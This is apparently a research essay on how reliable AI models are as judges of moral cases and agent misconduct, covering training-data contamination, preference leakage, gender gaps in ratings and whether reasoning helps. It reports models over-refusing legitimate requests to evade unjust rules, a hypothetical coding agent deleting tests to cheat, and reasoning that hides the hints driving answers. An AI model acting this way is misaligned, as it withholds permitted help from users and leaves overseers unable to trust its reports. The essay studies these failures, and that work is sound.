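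A model may also misjudge how common something is because people write about it often. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives the example of a young woman with a mobile breast lump. A model might suggest breast cancer because the training data contains so much about it, although a fibroadenoma, which is benign, is far more common in such patients. Similarly, a model judging coding agents could overestimate how often a deleted test means cheating if people mostly write about deleted tests when an agent has cheated.

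The same paper lists anchoring as a separate error, in which early information outweighs later evidence. In its example, a patient with a history of epilepsy collapses, and the model diagnoses a seizure even though the heart trace shows a complete block. The two errors can be hard to tell apart in altered classics, which often open in the familiar way and put the new fact later. Moving the new fact to the first sentence would help, because if the model still gives the famous answer, anchoring on the opening is a poor explanation.

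### The sperm donation case

The artificial-insemination case in the *Nature* roadmap by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors resembles incest, which most people condemn, though it isn't based on a famous case. A man donates sperm so that his son can have a child, which would make the son both the child's father and its genetic half-brother. But no relatives have sex, and the donor isn't genetically related to his son's partner, so the usual objections to incest mostly don't apply.

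The roadmap uses the case to expose imitation. *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, a trade-press report, explains that the situation is unlikely to appear in training data, and that a model which rejects it solely as incest is probably matching patterns. A model could also object on other grounds, such as pressure within the family or what the child will learn about its origins, and the rules on assisted reproduction vary a great deal between countries. If the model answers only "wrong", we can't tell which of these grounds, if any, produced the verdict.

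The class slides by Moore and Gottlieb illustrate the idea with two cases. In both, a man doesn't know he is infertile, but others do. In one, his father insists on having sex with the man's wife and asks her to keep it from her husband. In the other, the father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, with full disclosure and everyone's explicit consent.

A judge that condemns both versions is probably reacting to the family relationship. One that condemns only the first has done better, but the versions differ in several ways, and a judge that reacted only to the word "licensed" would give the same verdicts. A third version, in which the father donates through the clinic but he and the wife deceive the husband, would make the test more informative. If the judge accepts the open donation and condemns the secret one, the reason is probably the deception.

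A model's approval can also be imitation, because the internet has plenty of favourable discussion of clinics, consent and disclosure that the model could match to the second version. The case is therefore better for detecting bad judgment than for confirming good judgment. The roadmap recommends confirmatory evaluations alongside adversarial ones, which are designed to make imitation fail. It also suggests checking whether a model can apply biomedical ethics in one case and military rules of engagement in another, though the training data may cover both extensively.

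The sperm donation case is also useful as a test only for a limited time. *Nature* published it in February 2026, and it has since appeared in news reports that future models may train on. If a model answers the case carefully in 2027, its training data may have included an example of a careful answer.

### Finding cases the model has not seen

Evaluators have several ways to get fresh cases, and each leaves some form of contamination in place.

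The most direct safeguard against memorisation is to write new cases and keep them private, as Kilov and colleagues did for the harder experiment in *Discerning What Matters*. A model is then unlikely to have memorised the exact case, but the author may still retell an old story, since people who write moral dilemmas have usually read the classics. The cases are also hard to keep private, because evaluators have to send them to a commercial model to test it, and other researchers need to see them to check a result. A sensible compromise is to publish half of the cases and hold back the rest, then watch whether later models improve only on the published half.

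Material that appeared after a model's training data ends, such as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's Reddit posts, is easier to collect in bulk. It also lets an evaluator compare models whose data ends at different dates. Suppose a model whose data ends in June 2025 is right about 90% of earlier cases and 80% of later ones. The later cases may simply be harder, so the evaluator gives the same cases to a second model whose data runs past all of them. The second model is right about 88% of the earlier cases and 86% of the later ones. The first model fell by 10 points and the second by 2, so about 8 points of the first model's fall may be because it hadn't memorised the later cases. This assumes that the two models would otherwise find the later cases equally hard, which may not be true. The comparison also measures only memorisation, not the effect of resemblance to older cases.

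Generating the cases with a language model takes even less work. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov and colleagues arranged their generated cases on a grid, by type of moral concern and by social setting, from close relationships to distant ones. The types came from Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds. The grid makes the cases varied but doesn't make them unfamiliar.

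A more basic problem is that the generator and the judge learned from much the same text. A generator tends to write what its training made probable, and a judge with similar training will find those cases easy to recognise. Suppose that 10% of real cases are strange, and that a judge gets 95% of ordinary cases right but only 60% of strange ones. Its real accuracy is 91.5%. If only 1% of the generated cases are strange, its test score will be about 94.7%, roughly three points too high. A test of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten strange ones, too few to reveal that the judge gets four in ten of them wrong. If the generator also supplies the answers, it may make the same mistakes as the judge, and the test will then mark those mistakes as correct.

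Editing a classic case instead makes use of the model's familiarity with the original. It is the best of these methods for finding verdicts that a model has carried over from a famous case. But evaluators can edit only the classics they know of. A model may also have learned thousands of minor cases from forums and court reports, and nobody knows which of those to edit.

Edited versions of classic puzzles also become less useful as tests once they are widely known. A model can learn "father" as the answer to the altered surgeon riddle and still have the underlying weakness. It might even start answering "father" to the original. Evaluators should therefore ask both versions and keep making new edits to other cases. They should also vary the format. The roadmap, as quoted in UAB Reporter, describes some models that gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions, depending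 on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open answer. A model that has memorised a question in one format may not have a stable view of it in another.

### Judges that favour their relatives

Even when a case is new, an AI judge can favour an answer because of which model wrote it. Many developers train models on text that other models wrote, then use AI judges to compare the trained models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies judges that are related to the model that wrote the training text. The two can be the same model, one can derive from the other, or they can belong to the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges favoured the "student" models trained on text from these related models.

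Preference leakage is a wider problem than self-preference, in which a judge rates its own writing too highly. An evaluator can avoid self-preference by never letting a model judge itself. But preference leakage can affect a comparison between two models that the judge has never encountered, from companies unconnected to its developer, if one of them was trained on output from the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* describes the bias as harder to detect than previously identified biases in AI judges. Hiding the models' names would probably not help, because the judge can respond to the style of the text.

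A judge model's preference for a student trained on its own answers doesn't prove bias, since that student may be better. One way to separate bias from quality is to train two students from the same starting model on the same prompts, one with model A's answers and the other with model B's. Models A and B then both judge the students. Suppose A prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and B prefers A's student in 46%. If quality were all that mattered and both judges could recognise it, they should roughly agree, so the 14-point gap must have another explanation.

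Relatedness is an obvious possible explanation for the gap, but the gap alone can't show how much of it comes from each judge. Judge B might be neutral and judge A biased by 14 points, or the reverse. The judges may also favor different qualities. If A favors short answers, its student will have learned to write them, and A will then prefer the student for a quality that some people also value. Careful human ratings or an unrelated judge could help locate the bias, but an unrelated judge is hard to find when developers don't disclose their models' training text.

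Questions with known answers allow a stricter test of self-preference. The evaluator can collect wrong answers from the judge and from other models and measure how often the judge accepts each kind. If it accepts 30% of its own wrong answers and 18% of the others, it is 12 percentage points more lenient towards itself, and the quality of its correct answers can't be the reason. The leniency could still come from ignorance, since a model that doesn't know a fact will both make the mistake and fail to notice it afterwards. Rewriting the same wrong answers in another style would help to separate these explanations, because the difference should shrink if the judge prefers its own style but not if it lacks the knowledge.

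The findings of McCoy and colleagues suggest why a judge model might prefer the style of related models. A student model that learned from the judge writes text to which the judge assigns high probability, and the judge may treat probable text as better. This is only a plausible guess, because experiments on decoding ciphers don't show how a model chooses between two essays.

*Preference Leakage* is about choosing between answers, so applying it to verdicts on misconduct is an extrapolation. But a similar bias could arise in the case of the deleted test. Suppose the agent was trained on records produced by models in the judge's family, and explains the deletion in phrases that family tends to use. The judge may find the explanation convincing because it resembles what the judge would have written. To test for this, an evaluator could keep the facts of the record fixed, have people rewrite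 the explanation in several styles, and count how many verdicts change. A language model could do the rewriting faster, but judges from that model's family might favor its phrasing.

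## How do learned concepts and rules distort verdicts?

A judge can also go wrong on a case that resembles nothing in its training data. Concept contamination occurs when a model distorts its verdict by applying a learned category, theory or rule where the grounds for it are absent. Suppose a user tells a coding agent that it may remove faulty tests, and the agent is later recorded as having "tampered with the test suite". The judge may never have seen a similar case, but it has probably seen the word "tampered" many thousands of times, mostly in descriptions of wrongdoing. If that word leads it to answer "Yes, the agent cheated", the cause is a learned association, not a memorised case. Cummins had a similar worry about philosophers' tacit theories.

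### Separating a loaded word from a remembered case

Tests that alter famous cases keep the story and change a fact. To detect concept contamination, an evaluator instead keeps the facts and replaces the loaded words, so that "tampered with the test suite" becomes "deleted a test file". The evaluator can also keep the loaded word and change the setting, as when a report says that an assistant "tampered with the display" after a museum curator let it correct a wrong label. Contamination from famous cases and contamination from concepts should produce different results on these tests.

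| Edit | If the judge remembers a similar case | If the judge reacts to the word |
|---|---|---|
| Same story, loaded word replaced | The error probably remains | The error disappears |
| New story, loaded word kept | The error disappears | The error remains |

The comparison is fair only if every version states the relevant facts. "Tampered" suggests that nobody gave permission, so a judge with no other information can reasonably treat the word as evidence. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used a related check on test cases in which users complained about unfair rules. They had a language model screen each case by asking whether the facts still showed the rule to be unfair without the user's labels, such as "archaic" or "unjust".

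Replacing words in a case won't expose a concept that responds to the case's general pattern, such as a rule that a missing test always means cheating. To detect that, the evaluator has to add or remove permission to delete the test and check whether the verdict changes.

### Violence against women and men

The best-known experiments on this kind of distortion tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, Fulgu and Capraro (2024) asked it whether various acts were acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They asked each question 50 times in fresh conversations. Harassing a woman scored 1 every time, while harassing a man averaged 3.34 and sacrificing one person averaged 3.61. GPT-4 therefore rated sacrificing a person as more acceptable than harassing a woman.

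In a second experiment, the researchers compared abuse with torture and asked each question 20 times. Abusing a woman again scored 1, and abusing a man averaged 4.20. For torture the averages were 4.25 for a woman and 4.74 for a man, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the researchers asked GPT-4 to rank the acts by how wrong they were, it nearly always put sacrificing a person first, then torture, abuse and harassment, and it made no distinction by gender.

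Fulgu and Capraro attribute the gap to fine-tuning, the later training in which human raters shape a model's answers. They think raters paid special attention to harms such as harassment and abuse, which feature in debates about gender equality much more than torture does. They rejected the explanation that models absorb "moral chivalry" from ordinary text, because this human tendency to protect women from harm should have produced a clear gap for torture too.

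Another possible explanation is the wording. "Abuse" implies that an act is wrong, and "abuse a woman" probably appears mostly in text that condemns domestic violence. Torturing someone to stop a bomb, by contrast, is a standard topic in ethics, with published arguments on both sides. A model could learn this difference in pretraining, without any special attention from raters.

One of Fulgu and Capraro's experiments uses a longer story, in which a bomb disposal expert can disarm a nuclear bomb only by kidnapping an innocent person and using physical violence to cause extreme stress. The story doesn't mention abuse or harassment, yet GPT-4's average rating was 6.40 when Amanda did this to Adam and 1.75 when Andrew did it to Anna. The reported differences imply averages of 3.85 when Andrew did it to Adam and 3.10 when Amanda did it to Anna. The victim's gender therefore mattered whether a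 man or a woman used the violence, so GPT-4 was probably reacting to more than a few loaded words.

Stewart-Williams, in *AIs Are Dumb and Sexist*, concludes from these results that GPT doesn't reason about underlying harms. The ranking experiment suggests a narrower failure, because GPT-4 could rank the acts by severity and explain its ranking, but its one-number answers didn't match that ranking.

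### Do newer models show the same gap?

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated the abuse and torture questions with ten newer models, 50 times each, and asked for only a number. The table shows how many points higher each model rated the act when the victim was a man.

| Model | Gap for abuse | Gap for torture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original study) | 3.20 | 0.49 |
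| Qwen3.6 | 6.00 | 1.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.52 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 4.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.13 | 0.26 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.68 | 0.04 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.66 | 1.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast repeated GPT-4's pattern of a clear gap for abuse and none for torture. Even their results are weak evidence for the pattern, because both models rated torture at or near 7 for either victim, which left little room for a gap. The three models in the last row also gave the lowest or highest possible rating every time. GPT-5.5's results are the hardest to explain by fine-tuning, at least in the original form of that explanation, because its gap for torture was almost as large as its gap for abuse.

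Some models occasionally refused to answer, and all 24 refusals came when the victim was a woman. Bolzoni and Capraro left these out of the averages, which probably understates the gap. Claude Fable 5 refused 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman. Counting each refusal as a 1 would raise its gap for abuse from 0.27 to about 1.5 points.

The 50 repetitions measure how consistently a model answers one sentence, but not whether another wording would give the same result. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) used ten wordings and tested six "decision models", which return a probability for each option without writing anything first, so their answers are as unreflective as a language model's can be. All six rated insulting, harassing, abusing and torturing a man as more acceptable than doing the same to a woman under each of five threats, from a nuclear apocalypse to a kidnapped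 child, although some gaps were tiny. The result from the long story about the bomb expert did not replicate. The difference between the ratings for Amanda attacking Adam and Andrew attacking Anna was 4.65 points for GPT-4 but at most 0.88 for these models.

Havinga also found the gap in the "base models" that developers had trained further to make the decision models. This may not count against fine-tuning as the cause. Judging by their names, only one of the Qwen base models had been through pretraining alone, and the others had probably already had the kind of fine-tuning that Fulgu and Capraro blame. A better test would compare one model's answers to the same questions before and after fine-tuning, and the questions would describe a specific act instead of using the word "abuse".

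The gap may extend to wrongdoers as well as victims. Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, gave models accounts of misconduct that differed only in the actor's gender. Bolzoni and Capraro report that the ten models described men's conduct in more punitive terms.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

A model can also apply a learned rule where the reason for it is absent. Safety training teaches models to decline many requests for help with breaking rules, which makes sense when the rule protects someone. Pattison and colleagues tested whether models also decline when the rule doesn't deserve obedience, a habit they call blind refusal. They sorted the reasons for disobeying into four types and added a control group of good rules.

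| Family | Example or description |
|---|---|
| Illegitimate authority | A city council tries to regulate shipping between states, which is outside its jurisdiction. |
| Defective content | An employer bans the colour red for no reason. |
| Unfair application | Officials fine one street vendor for having no permit and ignore dozens of others. |
| Justified exception | A hiker crosses private farmland because a flood has washed out the only public trail. |
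| Control | The rule is just, and a legitimate authority applies it fairly. |

They combined these families with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords, and had a Gemini model write 1,290 requests for help, about 210 of them controls. They collected answers from 18 model configurations in seven model families. GPT-5.4 classified each answer as helping, refusing or deflecting. A deflecting answer offers sympathy or general information but not the help the user asked for. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the classifications and agreed closely with them.

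The models helped with 24.6% of the requests to evade bad rules and 4.2% of the controls. They were therefore somewhat sensitive to the quality of the rule, but still refused or deflected about three-quarters of the requests that the researchers thought deserved help. That figure overstates the problem, because 57.4% of the requests about bad rules called for knowledge that could be dangerous in itself, such as how to defeat a security system. In the remaining cases, the models failed to help 59.6% of the time. (Lazar's essay describes the cases as involving no prospect of harm, which is hard to square with the paper's own count.)

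Models differed greatly in how often they helped. The GPT-5.4 configurations helped with only 7.7–10.8% of the requests to evade bad rules. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of them, but also with 33.5% of the controls, which involved good rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it was more permissive rather than more discerning, although the gap between its two rates, 24.5 percentage points, is slightly above the average of 20.4. Claude and Gemini did best overall, though no model combined frequent help in the bad-rule cases with rare help in the controls.

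In 56.5% of these refusals, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience and then declined anyway, so "blind" doesn't quite describe many of them. The true share is probably lower, because GPT-5.4 found such discussion more often than human reviewers did. Still, many models seem to have detected that the rule lacked grounds and followed their training regardless. Most of the configurations also reasoned before answering, so these refusals can't show how the same models would judge the rules quickly.

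Some of the categories are also debatable. The definitions of justified exceptions include a driver who speeds through a school zone because he is late for work, and refusing to help him is plainly right. The screening should have removed such cases, but any that remained may have contributed to the rate of help for justified exceptions, which was the lowest of any family (22.7%).

### Might a developer want this caution?

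A developer could reply that the model has only the user's word for it that a rule is unjust. Let *p* be the probability that the user's account is true, *b* the benefit of helping if it is, and *h* the harm of helping if it isn't. Helping does more good than harm on average when

$$p > \frac{h}{b+h}$$

Someone who claims to be a tenant and asks how to disable a lock may be a burglar or the victim of an abusive landlord. If helping a burglar would do five times as much harm as helping a real tenant would do good, a model should help only when it is more than 83% sure the story is true. It could therefore be right to refuse even if it judges perfectly how the rule applies to the stated facts.

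This reply works best for dangerous requests and doesn't support a single policy for all requests. *Blind Refusal* includes a case in which a parent wants to take a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles. Very little harm could follow even if the parent is lying, so the required probability that the parent is telling the truth is low. The reply also doesn't justify treating an unjust rule as just. A model can say that a rule seems unfair and still decline to help someone break it.

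A developer's preference for caution also affects what an overseer can learn from a refusal. Lazar suspects that GPT models refuse so often because OpenAI's model spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to defer to authority. If he is right, their refusals are evidence of OpenAI's policy but only weak evidence of how the models judge the rules.

### Extending a concept to cases nobody considered

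Pattison and colleagues included only obvious injustices in their dataset, and they acknowledge that blind refusal in contested cases remains unmeasured. Contested cases are harder to score because people may not have settled how the concept applies. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, which Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic wrote in a personal capacity, describes much of philosophy as an attempt to extend concepts beyond the cases in which people learned them. Carlsmith argues that AI systems will have to do this often, and that there may be no objectively correct way to do it.

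One of Carlsmith's examples is whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. People with different values will disagree, but even people who start from the same values could refine them differently and reach different answers. They may still care how an AI system refines them, because they want it to reason in ways they would endorse after reflection. Carlsmith calls such reasoning "human-like philosophy". He expects advanced systems to be capable of it, and worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it, since no experimental result could correct them in ethics.

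His most worrying case is manipulation. People can recognise brainwashing, but they have no settled view on when an emotional appeal becomes manipulative. A very capable system might be able to predict that a person would approve of its conduct under one description and object under another. It couldn't settle the question by asking the person, because its choice of description would influence the answer.

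Carlsmith limits the argument by saying that many odd cases matter little, such as whether a self-replicating computer pattern counts as alive, and that nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI system shouldn't kill people. He also accepts that different people might endorse different extensions after reflection. That makes his standard hard to apply to an AI judge. An evaluator can't observe what people would think after reflecting well, only survey what they think now, and people who disagree today might still disagree after reflection.

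Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has worked on a more technical version of the problem. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he describes "model splintering", which happens when the features that define a goal or concept no longer occur together. Concept extrapolation is the attempt to extend the concept to cases where this has happened. The concept may have one clear successor, as energy did after Einstein's theory of relativity, or several, as when the old idea of temperature led both to a quantity in physics and to the study of how warm people feel.

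His main example is a set of images in which smiling people always have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people the word "sad". A system that learns to sort these images could be using the faces or the words. If *F* is the rule based on faces and *W* the rule based on words, then

$$F(x)=W(x)\quad\text{for every training image }x$$

A system could learn to judge whether people are happy by their expression or by their label. When both rules fit the training data perfectly, we can't tell from the data which one people meant. The rules give different verdicts only in cases like a frowning person labelled "happy". Armstrong's group built a benchmark in which a system has to detect that expression and label no longer match, and produce several candidate rules instead of silently keeping one.

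An AI judge could do the same with "cheating". If most agents in its training data deleted tests and hid the deletion, one candidate rule would be "removed a test without permission" and another would be "deceived the user". An agent that openly reports an unauthorised deletion breaks the first rule but not the second. A judge that returned both results would give an overseer much more information than a bare "Yes". But useful candidate rules are difficult to produce. Armstrong points out that even a simple image of two digits contains hundreds of features that could each support a rule, and that the system needs new examples to learn which of them can occur separately. He says his mathematical framework is so general that he can easily construct cases where extrapolation works and others where it fails. He considers how well extrapolation works for human values to be a mostly experimental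 question.

### Does "contamination" presuppose the right use of a concept?

Armstrong's favourite example of success is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. Most people today see this as a proper extension of the idea, but many readers in 1776 would have called it a distortion. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can call a concept's influence contamination without first deciding how people ought to use the concept.

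An evaluator can sometimes tell that a verdict is wrong without knowing the right one. Suppose an AI judge rules that a park's ban on vehicles applies to a "motorised wheelchair" but not to an "electric wheelchair", when both phrases describe the same chair. At least one of the verdicts must be wrong, whatever the ban ought to cover. The evaluator only needs to know that the two descriptions are equivalent and that the verdicts differ by more than the judge's answers normally vary when the wording stays the same.

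Even when a verdict stays the same under every wording, it can be hard to tell whether a rule has distorted it. Suppose a 1996 rule bans satellite dishes, which were then about six feet wide, and a resident now wants to install one the size of a laptop. A judge might say under every wording that the ban applies. If the ban was meant to keep out huge objects, the judge has stretched it too far, but if the neighbours didn't want any visible receivers, the verdict is correct. *Blind Refusal* uses such a ban in its taxonomy to illustrate an obsolete rule, but its screening instructions reject a nearly identical case because people might object to small dishes too. An evaluator who calls the judge's verdict contaminated is therefore assuming that the ban was meant only for huge dishes.

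The gap between male and female victims requires a similar decision. Havinga counts any effect of the victim's gender as bias, even though people show a similar tendency, and accepts that this is a moral position the data can't settle.

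## Is a verdict more reliable when the system reasons first?

Reasoning before answering often improves a system's verdicts when the answers can be checked, especially if the system has to calculate something. There is less evidence on contested cases, and most of it concerns the stability of verdicts rather than their accuracy.

### Small judges with reasoning on and off

*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, from September 2025, tested three small Qwen 3 models as judges. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off, so the researchers could compare each model with and without it. The models chose the better of two responses in RewardBench, a public set of labeled pairs, and saw every pair in both orders. The researchers also tried other ways to help the models judge without reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, and the average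 computation relative to a verdict with neither reasoning nor other help.

| Method | Easy chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdict | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0 |
| Several quick verdicts combined | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 3.0 |
| Seven solved examples in the prompt | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 8.2 |
| Written marking criteria | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3 |
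| Reasoning first | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8 |

Reasoning raised the average score by about 10.5 points and used less than twice the computation. Nearly all of the gain came from the hard chat pairs, maths and code.

Taking the majority of three quick verdicts barely helped, which suggests that the judge was mostly repeating its mistakes rather than making random errors. If each verdict on a hard pair had an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 65% of the time, but it was right only 61.7% of the time.

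Written criteria worked better than reasoning on the safety pairs, where the judge had to know what counts as a good refusal. The paper claims this advantage for every model size, but its smallest model scored 44.0% with criteria and 48.1% with reasoning, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The result makes sense for the two larger models, because a judge can't use reasoning to discover a policy it hasn't seen, such as a company's rule that agents may remove faulty tests.

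Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to irrelevant changes. When the two responses swapped places, its verdicts stayed the same in 91.3% of cases, up from 83.4% without reasoning. When another model padded the worse response with extra words, reasoning raised the figure from 73.9% to 83.5%. On the hard chat pairs, however, a label naming the supposed author, such as "Human Expert", changed slightly more verdicts with reasoning than without it.

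### Larger judges and closer comparisons

Feng and colleagues tested the consistency of bigger models. In their main experiments, the judge gave an explanation before its verdict. They then told the same thirteen models to give only the verdict, and again counted how often a judge's preference between the first and second answer failed to reverse when the answers were swapped. The easy comparisons used answers from six models of very different ability, while the hard ones used six answers from a single model.

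When the judges gave no explanation, ten of the thirteen became less consistent on the easy comparisons. On the hard ones, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. The share of inconsistent pairs rose from 41% to 65% for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, but fell from 47% to 35% for DeepSeek-V3.

Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation, while some of the strongest can do without it. Their figures support this only loosely. GPT-4o mini was the second least consistent judge on the hard comparisons, yet it improved without the explanation. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters hardly changed, while a much larger Qwen model got far worse.

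These results also don't directly measure accuracy. A judge that calls a tie in both orders counts as consistent, so one that called more ties when it had to answer at once would score better without judging any better. Some of the models, such as DeepSeek-R1, normally reason at length before their visible answer, so telling them to give only a verdict may have removed the explanation but not the reasoning.

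Another experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that what a judge writes matters more than how much it writes. When a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and used them for every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16.1%. Without fixed criteria, a judge might reward brevity in one comparison and detail in the next. Feng and colleagues also had copies of a model debate each hard comparison, which did not reliably help. Compared with an immediate verdict, debate raised the share of inconsistent pairs from 39% to 65% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but lowered it from 65% to 52% for the 30-billion-parameter one.

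### When reasoning repairs a verdict and when it spoils one

An average gain can hide verdicts that reasoning made worse. Let *g* be the share of cases that a judge gets right only with long reasoning, and *h* the share that it gets right only without. The change in accuracy is then

$$A_{\text{long}}-A_{\text{short}}=g-h$$

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen 3 judges with and without reasoning. In one comparison, reasoning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9%. Reasoning could have produced that 5.7-point gain by correcting 5.7% of the verdicts and introducing no errors, or by correcting 15.7% and introducing errors in another 10%. An overseer who relies on individual verdicts would want to know which of these happened.

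The instructions for the ordinary mode asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so its judgments were not strictly unreflective. The study therefore compares a little reasoning with a lot, which may understate the benefit of some reasoning over none. The gains were largest in maths and coding. They were small on safety and knowledge questions, where accuracy fell in some cases.

Zhang and colleagues give examples of each outcome. One maths problem asked how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The ordinary judge preferred the more detailed of two answers, which was wrong. The reasoning judge did the calculation, counting seven multiples of 7 and one more factor from 49, and chose the answer that gave 8. In another example, one answer attributed the colour of Mars to iron oxide and the other to copper oxide. Both judges chose iron oxide, so the extra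 reasoning was wasted.

Reasoning led to the wrong verdict on a medical question with several answer options. The reasoning judge focused on which tuning fork doctors use to test a patient's sense of vibration, treated this as the main question, and rejected the correct response. The ordinary judge chose the correct response, but this may have been luck, partly because it favoured that response for being "more detailed", the same quality that had misled it in the maths problem.

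When Zhang and colleagues asked their judge models before each comparison whether they needed to reason, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time. The researchers got better results from a router, a small separate network that uses a numerical summary of the question and the two answers to decide whether the judge should reason. With a pair of Llama-based judges, always reasoning gave 79.9% accuracy and took 4.1 times the usual computation. The router reached 80.4% with 2.5 times the computation, so it must have avoided some cases where reasoning turns a correct verdict into a wrong one.

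The router learns from cases with known answers, and new cases may be different. To prepare it for this, Zhang and colleagues give more weight in training to the cases where its choices lead to wrong verdicts. If *r* is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and *r̄* is the average, the weight of case *i* is

$$w_i\propto e^{(\bar r-r_i)/\tau}$$

At *τ* = 1, the setting used for the main tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. This weighting protects the router if difficult cases of a familiar kind become more common. It can't do much for a case unlike anything in the training set, because reweighting old cases doesn't add new ones. The router might therefore send a strange case to the quick judge because it resembles an easy one.

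Older research on people also gives reason to expect that reasoning first will sometimes hurt. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested AI models on tasks that people do worse when they deliberate, such as recognising a face after describing it in words. In one task, the models saw strings of letters that followed a hidden pattern and had to say whether new strings fitted it. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons first, scored up to 36 percentage points below GPT-4o, which answered directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, and both are now old. Reasoning also did not hurt the models on some other tasks where it hurts people. Still, the letter-string result fits Kahneman and Klein's account of nurses who recognised infections before they could say how. When a judgment depends on a pattern that is hard to put into words, writing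 about the case may shift attention to features that are easier to describe.

### How much a model can work out without writing

Models can do some complicated reasoning without writing it out, so we can't assume that every unreflective verdict is shallow. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tested this in December 2025 by giving models maths problems and requiring an immediate answer. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems that would take a strong school-age competitor around three and a half minutes. The length of problem that the best models could solve half the time had been doubling roughly every nine months. If the trend has continued, it is seven or eight minutes for the best models of October 2026.

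A language model estimated the human times, so the three and a half minutes is approximate. Models can also practise on maths problems with checked answers, which contested cases lack. But the result means a judge could do several steps of work on the deleted-test case, such as comparing the test with the requirements, before it writes "Yes". Greenblatt also found that repeating the problem in the prompt improved accuracy without any written reasoning. An evaluator who needs quick verdicts could try including the record twice.

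For oversight, this ability has a drawback. The more a model can work out silently, the less its written reasoning has to contain.

### Reasoning about quarrels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied both how they described the Reddit quarrels and how they asked the models to judge them. When the models had to explain before giving a verdict, 22.8% of the verdicts changed, compared with a noise floor of 8.3%.

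The effect is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it. The 8.3% comes from the full set of quarrels, while the tests of protocol used 1,200 versions chosen so that each of the four main verdicts was equally common. That gave extra weight to quarrels in which no one was at fault, whose verdicts change most easily, so the noise floor for this sample is probably higher than 8.3%. On the other hand, a count over three runs overstates how often a single verdict changes. Repeating the original protocol on the same 1,200 versions would give a fair baseline.

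Even a perfectly measured flip rate wouldn't show that the later verdicts were better. A verdict might flip because explaining first led the model to consider the other person's side of a quarrel, or because the explanation listed faults on both sides, which pushed the model to blame everyone.

The study also included three models that write long reasoning before they answer. Their verdicts flipped in 19.4% of cases when the protocol changed. This is slightly below 22.8%, but that figure came from different models, so the comparison is weak evidence that reasoning makes verdicts more stable. A better test would run one model with reasoning on and off and measure the noise floor for each setting.

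Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for traces in which a model checked its conclusion against the facts, reconsidered its first view or weighed another interpretation. Two people labelled 100 traces and agreed on 94.9% of them, and a Gemini model then labelled the rest. More checking of this kind was associated with less agreement between protocols, which seems to count against careful reasoning.

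Ambiguous quarrels probably cause both the checking and the disagreement between protocols. Suppose half of the quarrels are ambiguous, and a model checks its conclusion in 80% of these and 20% of the clear ones. Suppose also that the protocols agree on 60% of the ambiguous quarrels and 90% of the clear ones, whether or not the model checks. Agreement will then be 66% where the model checked and 84% where it didn't, even though checking had no effect. To find out whether checking causes instability, a researcher could run the same quarrel many times and compare the runs in which the model checked with those in which it didn't.

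Reasoning can also hide a judge's uncertainty. Suppose a judge that reasons about the deleted test reaches a confident "Yes" 73% of the time and a confident "No" the rest of the time. Once it has written its reasoning, the probability of its final word may be close to 100%. But if the evaluator runs it again from the beginning, the second verdict will differ from the first about 39% of the time, as with the quick judge in the opening example. An evaluator can read a quick judge's uncertainty from the token probabilities, but needs several complete runs to estimate a reasoning judge's.

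### Does the reasoning produce the verdict or defend it?

Reasoning that comes before a verdict can influence it, unlike an explanation added afterwards. But the reasoning may still justify a conclusion the model had already silently reached. Anthropic's "spider" experiment suggests this is possible.

Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested this by slipping hints into multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In the other cases, an overseer reading the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint.

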